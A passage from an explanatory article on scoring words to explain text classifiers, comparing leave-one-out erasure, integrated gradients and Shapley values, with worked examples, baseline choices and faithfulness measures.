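# Integrated Gradients and Shapley Values for Explaining Text Classifiers, Compared with Erasing Words

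## What does it mean to explain a text classifier by scoring its words?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters, systems that label a film review positive or negative, and systems that decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe to show. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with a hundred million parameters or more, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular email was marked as spam. A common way to explain a classifier's answer is therefore to score each word in the text by how much it contributed to that answer, usually showing the scores as a heat-map over the sentence.

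There are several ways to compute such scores. Erasure removes a word and measures how the output changes. Integrated gradients add up the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input along a path from an "empty" text to the real one. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the change in output from adding a word over all the orders in which the words could be added. Each method needs a way to present the model with a text that is missing a word, which is surprisingly hard.

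Small classifiers are still widely used alongside large language models, mostly because they are fast and cheap. According to Roitman (2026) in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a specialized model typically makes a decision in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model that writes out its answer takes half a second to five seconds and costs 40 to 400 times as much. These ranges depend heavily on hardware and model size.

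### From tokens to a class probability

A classifier of this kind first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, the 2018 model that many text classifiers build on, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, but rare words are split into pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of "Sanitas", which becomes "San" and "##itas". Attribution methods score tokens, so getting a score for "Sanitas" requires adding the two pieces' scores or treating the pieces as one unit.

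The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector it learned in training (768 numbers in BERT). It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position and passes the results through a stack of layers (twelve in BERT). Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the other tokens' vectors. By the end, the vector for "good" in "not good" differs from the vector for "good" in "good film". This dependence on context is much of the reason these models work well, but it also makes scoring words separately awkward, because each word's effect depends partly on the other words.

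To classify, BERT puts a special token, [CLS], at the front of the text. Its final vector, h, represents the whole input. Fine-tuning, a second round of training on labelled examples, produces a matrix of weights W with one column per class, and multiplying h by W gives one number per class. These numbers are the logits. They can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

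probability of class j = exp(logit of j) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Suppose a classifier gives the review "entirely predictable and lacks energy" logits of 2.0 for negative, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for positive. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039, so the classifier predicts "negative".

An attribution divides the credit or blame for one of these output numbers among the input features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses f for the model, x for the input, f(x) for the output, and φ for the list of scores, one per feature. The scores apply only to that one prediction, so we can't infer from a high score for "predictable" in this review how the word would score in a review that praises a thriller for being anything but predictable.

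Anyone scoring words must first choose which output number to split among them. Sarpong and Commey use the logit, while many experiments use the probability, and a word's effect can look quite different depending on which is used. If there are two classes and a word widens the gap between their logits from 4 to 6, the probability of the favored class rises only from 0.982 to 0.998.

### Removing one word at a time

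The most direct way to find out what a word does is to take it away. Write N for the full set of tokens and v(S) for the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present. The rule v is called the value function. Leave-one-out, the simplest form of erasure, gives token i the score

φᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

A positive score means the output fell when the token was erased. The method requires one extra run of the model per token, so a 20-token review takes 21 runs. It doesn't need access to the model's internals.

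For text, the idea goes back to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They trained three sentiment models on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews labelled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Then they erased words and recorded the relative change in S = −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label. With the sign that matches their published tables, a word's importance in a sentence is

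importance = (S after erasing − S before) / S before

and they averaged this over the test sentences containing the word. In their strongest model, a bidirectional LSTM (a type of network that reads a sentence in both directions), "masterpiece" came first with 104. To get a feel for that number: if the model had given the correct label a probability of 0.98, a score of 104 in that sentence would mean that erasing the word cut the probability to about 0.12. The same word scored 32 in a one-directional LSTM and 3.3 in a plain recurrent network.

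Li and colleagues suggest that the LSTMs' gates, which control what information passes through, make them better at focusing on sentiment words. That may be right, but dividing by "S before" also inflates the scores of any model that was very confident to begin with, so confidence could explain some of the gap.

Negative scores mark words whose removal makes the correct label more probable. They can't go below −1, because −log P can't go below zero. "Skip" scored −0.83 in a review urging people to skip work to see the film, and "bonehead" scored −0.82 in a line praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In both cases the model counted a usually negative word against a positive review. Scoring the correct label, as Li and colleagues did, is useful for this sort of error analysis, but explaining what a classifier decided requires scoring the label it chose.

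Leave-one-out understates the importance of words that duplicate each other. Suppose a review reads "great, superb", and the classifier's score for "positive" is 0 with neither word, 0.9 with either word alone and 1.0 with both. Removing either word lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.9, so each word gets 0.1. The attributions add up to 0.2, although the two words together account for the whole 1.0. Someone reading the heat-map would conclude that neither word mattered much.

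Words that affect the score only in combination cause the opposite error. If "must see" scores 0.8 and either word alone scores 0, removing either word lowers the score by 0.8. The two attributions then add up to 1.6, twice the phrase's score.

Redundancy is still a problem when removal is replaced with a gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in the input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates this with a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs sum to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 does not change the output, and the gradient is also zero. This flattening is called saturation. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports it in Inception, a large image classifier, even in the scores before the softmax.

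In "great, superb", whichever word is added first raises the classifier's output by 0.9, and the second raises it by only 0.1. Leave-one-out measures only the 0.1 because it always treats the word being scored as the last one added. Shapley values also consider the other orders, and integrated gradients add up the gradient as the input moves from the baseline to the full text, which includes the stretch before the output flattens.

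Li and colleagues' own remedy was to look for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. For "great, superb" that set would have to contain both words, assuming the label flips somewhere below 0.9. Checking every subset is impractical, because a 20-word text has over a million of them and the hotel reviews they used averaged 120 words. They instead trained a second model by reinforcement learning to pick words to delete, with a larger reward for flipping the label with fewer deletions. The result only approximates the smallest set, and it doesn't show how much each word contributed.

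### What a missing word looks like

The leave-one-out formula contains v(N without i), the output with token i absent. This quantity is undefined until someone decides which sequence of vectors counts as "the same text without this word", because the network computes an output for whatever sequence it receives. The value of 0 for "neither word" in the last example depends on the same decision. A classifier given an empty text still returns probabilities, and they need not be neutral.

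This problem is easier for image classifiers. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* scales all the pixel intensities of a picture up from zero, so it starts from a black image, which is a valid picture with nothing in it, and the steps in between are dim copies of the original. Blacking out single pixels can still create dots that the model treats as content, as *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out. Text has no equivalent of black, because no word is neutral in every sentence, and it has no equivalent of dimming either. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) notes that one can darken a pixel to a quarter of its brightness, but multiplying a token by 0.25 does not produce a token. One can multiply the token's embedding by 0.25, but the resulting vector generally belongs to no word.

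This is the baseline problem. A baseline is the input, or the stand-in for single tokens, that represents absence. Text offers no natural one, and the attributions depend on which one is chosen. The usual candidates are these:

- **Deletion** takes the token out and closes the gap, so the text gets shorter and later tokens change position.
- **The zero vector** keeps the position but replaces the token's embedding with zeros, a value that normally matches no token in the vocabulary.
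- **[PAD]** is the filler token that brings short texts up to a common length for processing, and models normally ignore the positions it occupies.
- **[UNK]**, for "unknown", stands for any string that the vocabulary cannot represent.
- **[MASK]** is the blank in the fill-in-the-blank exercise on which BERT and similar masked language models train.

Deleting a word can do more than remove one piece of information from a sentence, even though it looks like the most harmless way to erase the word. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting "film" leaves the ungrammatical "the was not good", which hardly anyone would write.

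[MASK] is the best-justified choice, at least for BERT-like models. *BERT* (2018) describes a training procedure that picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of those with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, leaves the remaining 10% unchanged, and has the model predict the original tokens. The model has therefore constantly seen [MASK] used to mark a missing token. However, it saw [MASK] while learning to fill blanks, and the labelled sentences from which it later learned to classify contain no [MASK], a mismatch that *BERT* acknowledges.

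Models that generate text from left to right usually don't train on a symbol for missing information, such as [MASK]. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses [MASK] as its baseline because its model learned to treat the symbol as missing information, while a left-to-right model never learns to treat zero embeddings or padding that way.

Replacing a word can produce an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) warn in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* that a model may behave erratically on such input. If the output drops by 0.3 when a zero vector replaces "superb", the cause might be the loss of "superb", the strange vector in the middle of the sentence, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature-attribution method makes assumptions,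 and that a heat-map means little unless those assumptions are stated with it. This seems right for text, because the replacement is part of what the score measures.

### How to tell whether the scores are right

A heat-map that highlights "masterpiece" looks convincing, but it may not be correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier made its decisions.

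Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges therefore cannot establish faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also think the useful question is how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs. Asking only whether it is faithful is pointless, in their view, because every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find a counter-example.

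The standard way to put a number on this is the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored tokens and measures how far the output falls. If the scores are faithful, it should fall a long way. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, turned the idea into two widely used measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the tokens that the explanation picks out as important. Then

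comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence when the chosen tokens are removed. It also has low sufficiency, which despite the name means that those tokens alone nearly reproduce the prediction. In the "great, superb" case, an explanation that picks only "great" has a sufficiency of 0.1, which is fine, but its comprehensiveness is also 0.1, which is poor, because the model can still use "superb" when "great" is removed. Picking both words gives a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1.0.

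Attribution methods produce a ranking, so someone must decide how many tokens to take from the top. DeYoung and colleagues avoid fixing one cutoff by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaging the drops:

average comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × sum over k from 0 to |B| of [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)]

Here |B| = 5 is the number of cutoffs, and rₖ contains the tokens up to the k-th cutoff, with nothing removed at k = 0. They call this the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) and compute a matching version for sufficiency.

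Their results on film reviews show that the more plausible of two methods can be the less faithful one. They compared attention weights, which the model itself assigns to its tokens internally, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, compared with 0.058 for random scores).

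The test somewhat favored LIME, which learns its scores by altering the text, as the test itself does. It favors erasure more strongly, because leave-one-out ranks tokens by the same drop that comprehensiveness measures, at least for the first token removed. The deletion test also needs a stand-in for the missing words, because m(x without r) is the classifier's output on a text with words removed. A method can do well on the test by finding either the words the classifier used or the words whose removal leaves the strangest text.

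## How do integrated gradients score words?

The cheapest way to score words in a neural network is to take the gradient of the output with respect to the input. One forward pass and one backward pass, the same calculation that drives training, give the slope of the output for every number in the input at once. But the gradient can miss an important input once the output has saturated. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

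f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output increases from 0 to 1. Only x changed, so x should get all the credit for the increase. But the gradient at 2 is zero because f is flat there.

The output of real text classifiers appears to flatten too. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) scores the tokens of "A very funny movie." in a BERT sentiment classifier by multiplying each token's gradient by its embedding. All five scores are within 0.0005 of zero. The resulting ranking has a comprehensiveness of only 0.33, compared with 0.90 for a method that searches near the input for larger gradients. The paper suggests that saturation may be the cause but doesn't prove it.

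### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients measure the slope at many points between the baseline and the input. Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ for the i-th number in each. The attribution of that number is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The partial derivative is the slope of the output at that point when only the i-th number changes. The integral averages this slope over the whole line, and the attribution is that average multiplied by the factor in front, which is the change in the i-th number from the baseline to the input.

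In the one-input example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

This match holds in general. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output as the point moves along the line. All the input numbers move together, so by the chain rule

g′(α) = sum over i of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

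Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The right-hand side becomes the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side becomes g(1) − g(0), so

sum over i of φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. It requires the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling operations meet this condition.

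Completeness rules out the wrong totals that leave-one-out gave for "great, superb" and "must see", because if the classifier scores 0 at the baseline, the attributions must add up to the phrase's full score. But completeness doesn't determine how the words should share that total. A method that gave the whole total to the first word of every text would satisfy it, and so would integrating gradients along any other smooth path from the baseline to the input. Justifying the straight line therefore requires further axioms.

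The equation also shows that the scores explain the difference between two outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, because the scores then divide up the prediction itself. A two-class text classifier may well give 0.5 for an "empty" text, in which case the scores explain only the rise from 0.5.

### From a path through embeddings to a score for each word

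The path runs through the embeddings because we cannot take a gradient with respect to a word. A token's number in the vocabulary is just a label, and there is nothing between one label and the next. In BERT, a 20-token text is 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers at this stage, and the formula gives each of them an attribution.

Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for the company's explanation software, shows the usual procedure on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The baseline replaces every token with [PAD] except [CLS] and the end marker [SEP]. Those two tokens have the same vector at both ends of the path, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and their scores are zero. The path can also start deeper in the network, but each token's vector there already contains information from the other tokens, so its score no longer reflects one word alone.

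Along the path, all the word embeddings move from the baseline to their actual values together. With a zero baseline, the halfway point is a sequence in which every embedding has half its normal size. Integrated gradients therefore rely on the network's behavior at off-distribution inputs, as erasure often does. Erasure normally leaves the remaining words intact, though, while integrated gradients alter every word at every intermediate point. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) therefore proposes a path that stays closer to real words.

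To get one score per token, the standard method adds up the attributions of its embedding dimensions. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, write the same thing as a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results:

score of token i = (embedding of i − baseline embedding of i) · (average gradient for i)

A toy classifier makes the whole calculation simple enough to do by hand. It adds up the embeddings of the words, takes the dot product of the sum with a weight vector w to get the logit z, and applies the sigmoid function to turn z into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Suppose w·e is 3 for "great" and 1 for "film", where e is the word's embedding. The logit for "great film" is then 4, and the probability of "positive" is 0.9820. A zero baseline replaces both embeddings with zero vectors, so the logit is 0 and the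 probability is 0.5.

At position α on the path, the logit is 4α. The gradient for each word is the slope of the sigmoid at 4α times w, and its dot product with the word's embedding e is that slope times w·e. The average slope of the sigmoid between 0 and 4 is (0.9820 − 0.5)/4 = 0.1205. Since w·e is 3 for "great" and 1 for "film", "great" scores 3 × 0.1205 = 0.3615 and "film" scores 1 × 0.1205 = 0.1205. The two scores add up to 0.4820, which is the sigmoid's rise from 0.5 to 0.9820.

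Other methods give quite different numbers for the same two words:

| Method | "great" | "film" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full text × embedding | 0.0530 | 0.0177 | 0.0707 |
| Leave-one-out, with a zero vector for the missing word | 0.2510 | 0.0294 | 0.2804 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.3615 | 0.1205 | 0.4820 |

The gradient is small because the sigmoid is nearly flat at a logit of 4. Leave-one-out gives "film" a very low score because "great" alone brings the probability to 0.9526. Integrated gradients preserve the 3-to-1 ratio between the words' contributions to the logit.

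Some researchers combine the embedding dimensions in other ways. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared attributions. The mean is harmless, since it only divides every summed score by the same number (768 in BERT), but the norm loses the sign. If a token's embedding has two dimensions with attributions of 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 0.3 and the norm is about 0.54. If both signs flip, the sum becomes −0.3 but the norm is still 0.54, so a reader can't tell whether the word counted for or against the class. The norms also don't add up to f(x) − f(x′).

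The norm is still useful because large positive and negative attributions within one embedding can cancel, leaving a sum near zero for a token to which the model is quite sensitive. In the "very funny movie" example, ranking tokens by the norm of their gradients raised comprehensiveness from 0.33 to 0.54, and *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* suggests that cancellation is the likely explanation. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) rank tokens by the norm and keep the signed sum for checking completeness.

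The sign of a word's score depends on the class whose output the method explains. In Seldon's tutorial, the model classifies "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you" as negative. The method explains the probability of the negative class, so "dislike" has a positive score and "love" has a negative one.

Adding up the scores of a split word's pieces also preserves completeness. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, do this for a model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. For their heat-maps, they also merge grammatically related words into one unit, because in a phrase such as "are not lazy" most of the score fell on "not". They then hide scores whose sign opposes the overall prediction and scores below the average. This makes the maps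 easier to read, but the colors no longer account for the whole output, and a reader sees none of the evidence against the prediction.

### Explaining a logit or a probability

The formula works for any output number, and the choice of number greatly changes the size of the scores for "great film". If the target is the logit, "great" receives 3 and "film" receives 1, with no saturation because this classifier's logit is a plain sum. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026), which works with images, uses logits to avoid saturation. A deep network's logits can still flatten, so using them removes only the saturation that the final sigmoid or softmax adds.

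Switching from one target to the other can also change the ranking of the words. For a two-class model with logit z and probability p,

slope of p = p(1 − p) × slope of z

The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.018 when p is 0.982. Integrating the gradient of the probability therefore gives most weight to the part of the path where the classifier is undecided. A word whose effect appears only late on the path, after the classifier has become confident, gets less credit than it would if the target were the logit. A plain gradient is taken at a single point, so the factor is the same for every word and doesn't change their ranking.

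Bastings and colleagues observed this in practice when they trained classifiers on data containing a planted token that gives away the label and checked whether each method ranked that token first. Among the gradient-based methods they tried, the choice between logit and probability mattered much only for integrated gradients. On BERT and short film reviews, with a [MASK] baseline, integrated gradients ranked the planted token first in 71% of cases for the logit and 48% for the probability. With a [PAD] baseline, the figures were 79% and 81%, so the logit isn't always the better target.

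Probabilities do have one advantage over logits when there are more than two classes. The logit for "negative" can rise while the probability of "negative" falls, because another class's logit has risen faster. The probability, or the difference between two logits, may therefore be more useful for explaining why the classifier preferred one class to the others.

### Computing the scores in steps

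Computers approximate the integral with a sum. The recipe in Sundararajan and colleagues is:

φᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × sum over k from 1 to m of ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

In words:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps, m.
2. Build m inputs at equal intervals along the line, ending at the real text.
3. Compute the gradient of the chosen output at each of them.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by the difference between input and baseline.
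5. Add the results over each token's embedding dimensions.
6. Compare the total with f(x) − f(x′), and increase m if they disagree.

Integrated gradients require m gradient computations, however many tokens the text has. Leave-one-out requires more computation as the text gets longer, so it needs less than integrated gradients for a short review but can need more for a long document. Integrated gradients also require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with classifiers available only through an online service.

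Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the error within 5%. For the "great film" classifier, 20 steps are just enough. They give a total of 0.459, which is 4.8% short of 0.482, while five steps give 0.388, which is 19% short. Measuring the gradient at the middle of each interval is much more accurate here, with five steps giving 0.4825, an error of about 0.1%. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* notes that this midpoint rule is more accurate for sufficiently smooth functions and needs the same number of gradients. Seldon's tutorial uses 50 steps of a more refined rule called Gauss–Legendre.

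The output of a network with many layers changes more sharply along the path than a single sigmoid does, so it takes more steps to approximate. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system, which they attributed to the network being highly nonlinear. Aghababaei and colleagues tried 50 to 1,000 steps on a model built on RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) and found that the error leveled off at about 300 steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports that three language models with seven or eight billion parameters needed about 500 steps, and uses 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen.

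As the number of steps increases, the ranking of words tends to settle before their scores do. In the "great film" example, the ratio between the two words' scores is 3 to 1 for any number of steps, even when the total is 19% too low. In real networks the ratio can change, but experiments also suggest that rankings settle first. Aghababaei and colleagues saw almost no change in comprehensiveness or sufficiency above 50 steps. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses integrated gradients to help detect news texts in which an attacker has swapped words. Its ranking of the swapped words stopped improving after 25 steps, although detection kept improving up to 100. Bastings and colleagues found little difference between 100 and 1,000 steps in most settings. A few dozen steps are probably enough for a heat-map from a BERT-sized classifier, but several hundred are advisable if the scores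 will be used as shares of the output.

The completeness check in step 6 is easy to run, but it can miss errors in individual token scores. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the total score and f(x) − f(x′) equals the numerical error in the integral of the *summed* gradients. If one token's score is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, these errors cancel and the gap is zero.

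Achara and colleagues explained a classifier's uncertainty, a number between 0 and 1, using expected gradients. This variant of integrated gradients samples points on the path at random and usually averages over many baselines. In their tests, a stable token ranking was no evidence that the values were right. On four test cases with ordinary prompts as baselines, taking more samples barely changed the ranking (a median correlation of 0.995), but the total still missed its target by a median of 0.065. With a zero baseline, the correlation was 0.984 and the median miss was 0.64, more than half the full range of the uncertainty.

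They also found a case in which the check passed but the scores explained the wrong change. Adding a test result to a medical question lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To use the question without the result as a baseline, they had to pad and align it to the same length, which changed the model's output for it. The difference between input and baseline became a rise of 0.003 instead of the drop of 0.479 they wanted to explain. Integrated gradients accounted for that rise to within about 0.00001. Running the baseline text through the model normally and comparing the output with f(x′) would catch this error before anyone computes a gradient.

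### The first uses on text

The early applications, from 2016 to 2019, used older kinds of network than today's transformers. *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, applied the method to an LSTM that predicted the next word. Given "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The plain gradient score for "more" was slightly negative, at −0.0009. Integrated gradients gave "more" 0.6609, "claimed" 0.1890, "shareholders" −0.1363 and "the" −0.1814. These scores add up to 0.5322, close to the predicted probability. The large score for "more" makes sense because "than" often follows it.

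In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a classifier that reads a question about a table and predicts the type of answer, such as a number, a date or yes/no. They used the zero vector as the baseline, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so the embedding of a word with no importance would approach zero. Many of the high scores matched rules a person might write, such as "how many" indicating a number, and others suggested new rules, such as "total number" indicating the same. The scores also showed that the classifier mistakenly treated "charles" as evidence for a yes/no answer in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish". Presumably the name had appeared in too many yes/no questions in the training data. Test accuracy alone would not reveal such a rule if the test questions had the same pattern.

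The same paper used attributions to align words in Google's translation system. The method scored every English token for its contribution to the probability of each German token. For "good morning ladies and gentlemen", most of the attribution for the German "und" went to "and", and most of the attribution for "morgen" went to "morning". The researchers judged these alignments by whether they made intuitive sense, and that test is more evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

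Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, applied integrated gradients to toxic-comment classifiers. Their network, trained on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. Integrated gradients assigned most of the score for "I am gay" to the word "gay". Across the test set, "gay" had an average attribution of 0.272, compared with −0.002 for the average word in the vocabulary.

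Liu and Avci then used the attributions to fix the problem. The integrated gradients formula is itself differentiable, so they could add a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = sum over chosen tokens of (attribution − target)²

They set the target attribution to zero for a list of identity terms. After training, "I am gay" scored 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144, and accuracy on the original test set rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. But training time rose from one minute to 30 minutes with 50 steps per attribution, or to six minutes with 10 steps.

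Liu and Avci generated sentences from templates, putting different identity terms into the same context. After this kind of training, a measure of how unevenly false alarms fell across the terms dropped from 2.77 to 0.01. The measure depends only on the classifier's predictions, so the drop is stronger evidence than low attributions, which would prove little by themselves because the training lowers them directly.

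## How do Shapley values score words, and what does computing them cost?

Unlike integrated gradients, Shapley values require only the classifier's outputs and treat each token as either present or absent. But computing them usually takes far more runs of the classifier.

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit on any day depends on which employees choose to work. An employee may add a lot to the profit alongside some colleagues and almost nothing alongside others, so Shapley's solution averages the employee's contribution over all possible sets of colleagues. In a text classifier, the tokens take the place of the employees. A coalition is a subset S of the tokens, and the value function v(S)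 is, as before, the classifier's output when some stand-in replaces all the other tokens.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these scores:

| Tokens present | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −0.8 |
| "not bad" | 0.6 |

We now reveal the words one at a time. If "not" comes first, it lowers the score by 0.2, and "bad" then raises it from −0.2 to 0.6, a gain of 0.8. If "bad" comes first, it lowers the score by 0.8, and "not" then raises it from −0.8 to 0.6, a gain of 1.4. A word's Shapley value is its average change to the score over the two orders, which is (−0.2 + 1.4)/2 = 0.6 for "not" and (−0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0 for "bad".

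Leave-one-out counts only the change each word makes when it is added last, so it gives "not" 1.4 and "bad" 0.8. These add up to 2.2, although the phrase scores only 0.6. The Shapley values do add up to 0.6, but "bad" gets zero because adding it first lowers the score by 0.8 and adding it last raises the score by 0.8. Someone who sees the word uncolored in the heat-map might wrongly conclude that it had no effect on the classifier's score.

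### The general formula

For a text of n tokens, the Shapley value of token i is

φᵢ = sum over every S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of tokens in S. The second bracket is the token's marginal contribution to S, the change in output when i joins. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the tokens in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the tokens before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. Summing over subsets with these weights therefore gives the same result as averaging over orders.

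Shapley values also satisfy completeness. Revealing the tokens in any order takes the output from v(∅), with no tokens present, to v(N), with all of them, so the changes add up to v(N) − v(∅). Each token's score is its average change over all orders, so the scores have the same sum. In "great, superb" each word now gets 0.5, and in "must see" each gets 0.4, so the totals match the phrases' scores of 1.0 and 0.8.

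The orders determine only when each token appears. The tokens keep their places in the sentence, so the classifier never receives "bad not". Shapley values therefore score the presence of words and can miss how the classifier uses word order. Lu and Datta (2022) demonstrated this in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*. They trained LSTMs to recognize three patterns in strings of eight symbols: a repeated symbol at the start, two identical symbols side by side, and a repeated symbol anywhere. On strings that began with a repeated symbol, all three kinds of model had the same Shapley values, which divided the credit equally between the first two symbols. Lu and Datta then added each symbol's position as an extra player, doubling the number of players from n to 2n. The new scores showed that position affected the outputs of the models trained on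 the first two patterns but not those of the models trained on the third.

### Which texts the classifier has to read

In a random order, a token is equally likely to take any position, so the number of tokens before it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. In a 20-token review, a token's marginal contribution is therefore measured, on average, with about half of the other 19 tokens missing. Leave-one-out uses only the case where all the other tokens are present. That case has a weight of 1/20 in the Shapley value for this review and 1/500 for a 500-token document.

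Averaging over word orders lets Shapley values account for duplicated words, since "great" gets credit in the orders where "superb" hasn't appeared yet. But most of the score then comes from the classifier's outputs on fragments. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) discusses the review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." Scoring "not" involves inputs such as "It not heartwarming", which rarely occur in real data and may be meaningless to the classifier. Leave-one-out also produces ungrammatical texts, but each is missing only one word, so its scores depend much less on how the classifier handles off-distribution inputs.

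Computing Shapley values exactly requires running the classifier on every subset of the tokens. A text with n tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 16,384 for 14 tokens and about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for 50. At 10 milliseconds per run, the 50-token text would take more than 350,000 years. Computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient exact method that works for every value function. People therefore estimate them for anything longer than a short sentence.

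### Estimating by sampling orders

The most direct estimate uses a random sample of the orders:

1. Put the tokens in a random order.
2. Start with every token hidden and record the classifier's output.
3. Reveal the tokens one by one in that order, running the classifier each time and crediting each token with the change it causes.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each token's credits.

The output after one token appears is also the output before the next one appears, so one run provides both. The texts with no tokens and with all tokens are the same in every order, so m orders take m(n − 1) + 2 runs. The estimated scores add up to v(N) − v(∅) even when m is small, so the completeness check can't detect sampling error here, although it helps catch numerical errors in integrated gradients.

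The sampling error shrinks slowly. In one random order of "not bad", the credit for "not" is either −0.2 or 1.4, which is 0.8 away from the true value in both cases. If we average m independent random orders, the typical error is 0.8/√m. That is 0.16 for 25 orders, and getting it down to 0.01 would take 6,400. (With only two words, of course, anyone would simply try both orders.)

Following each order with its reverse is a simple way to reduce the error. For "not bad", one order and its reverse give the exact answer. They also give the exact answer for longer texts if the words interact only in pairs, because each word in an interacting pair comes second in exactly one of the two orders. Interactions among three or more words still leave some error.

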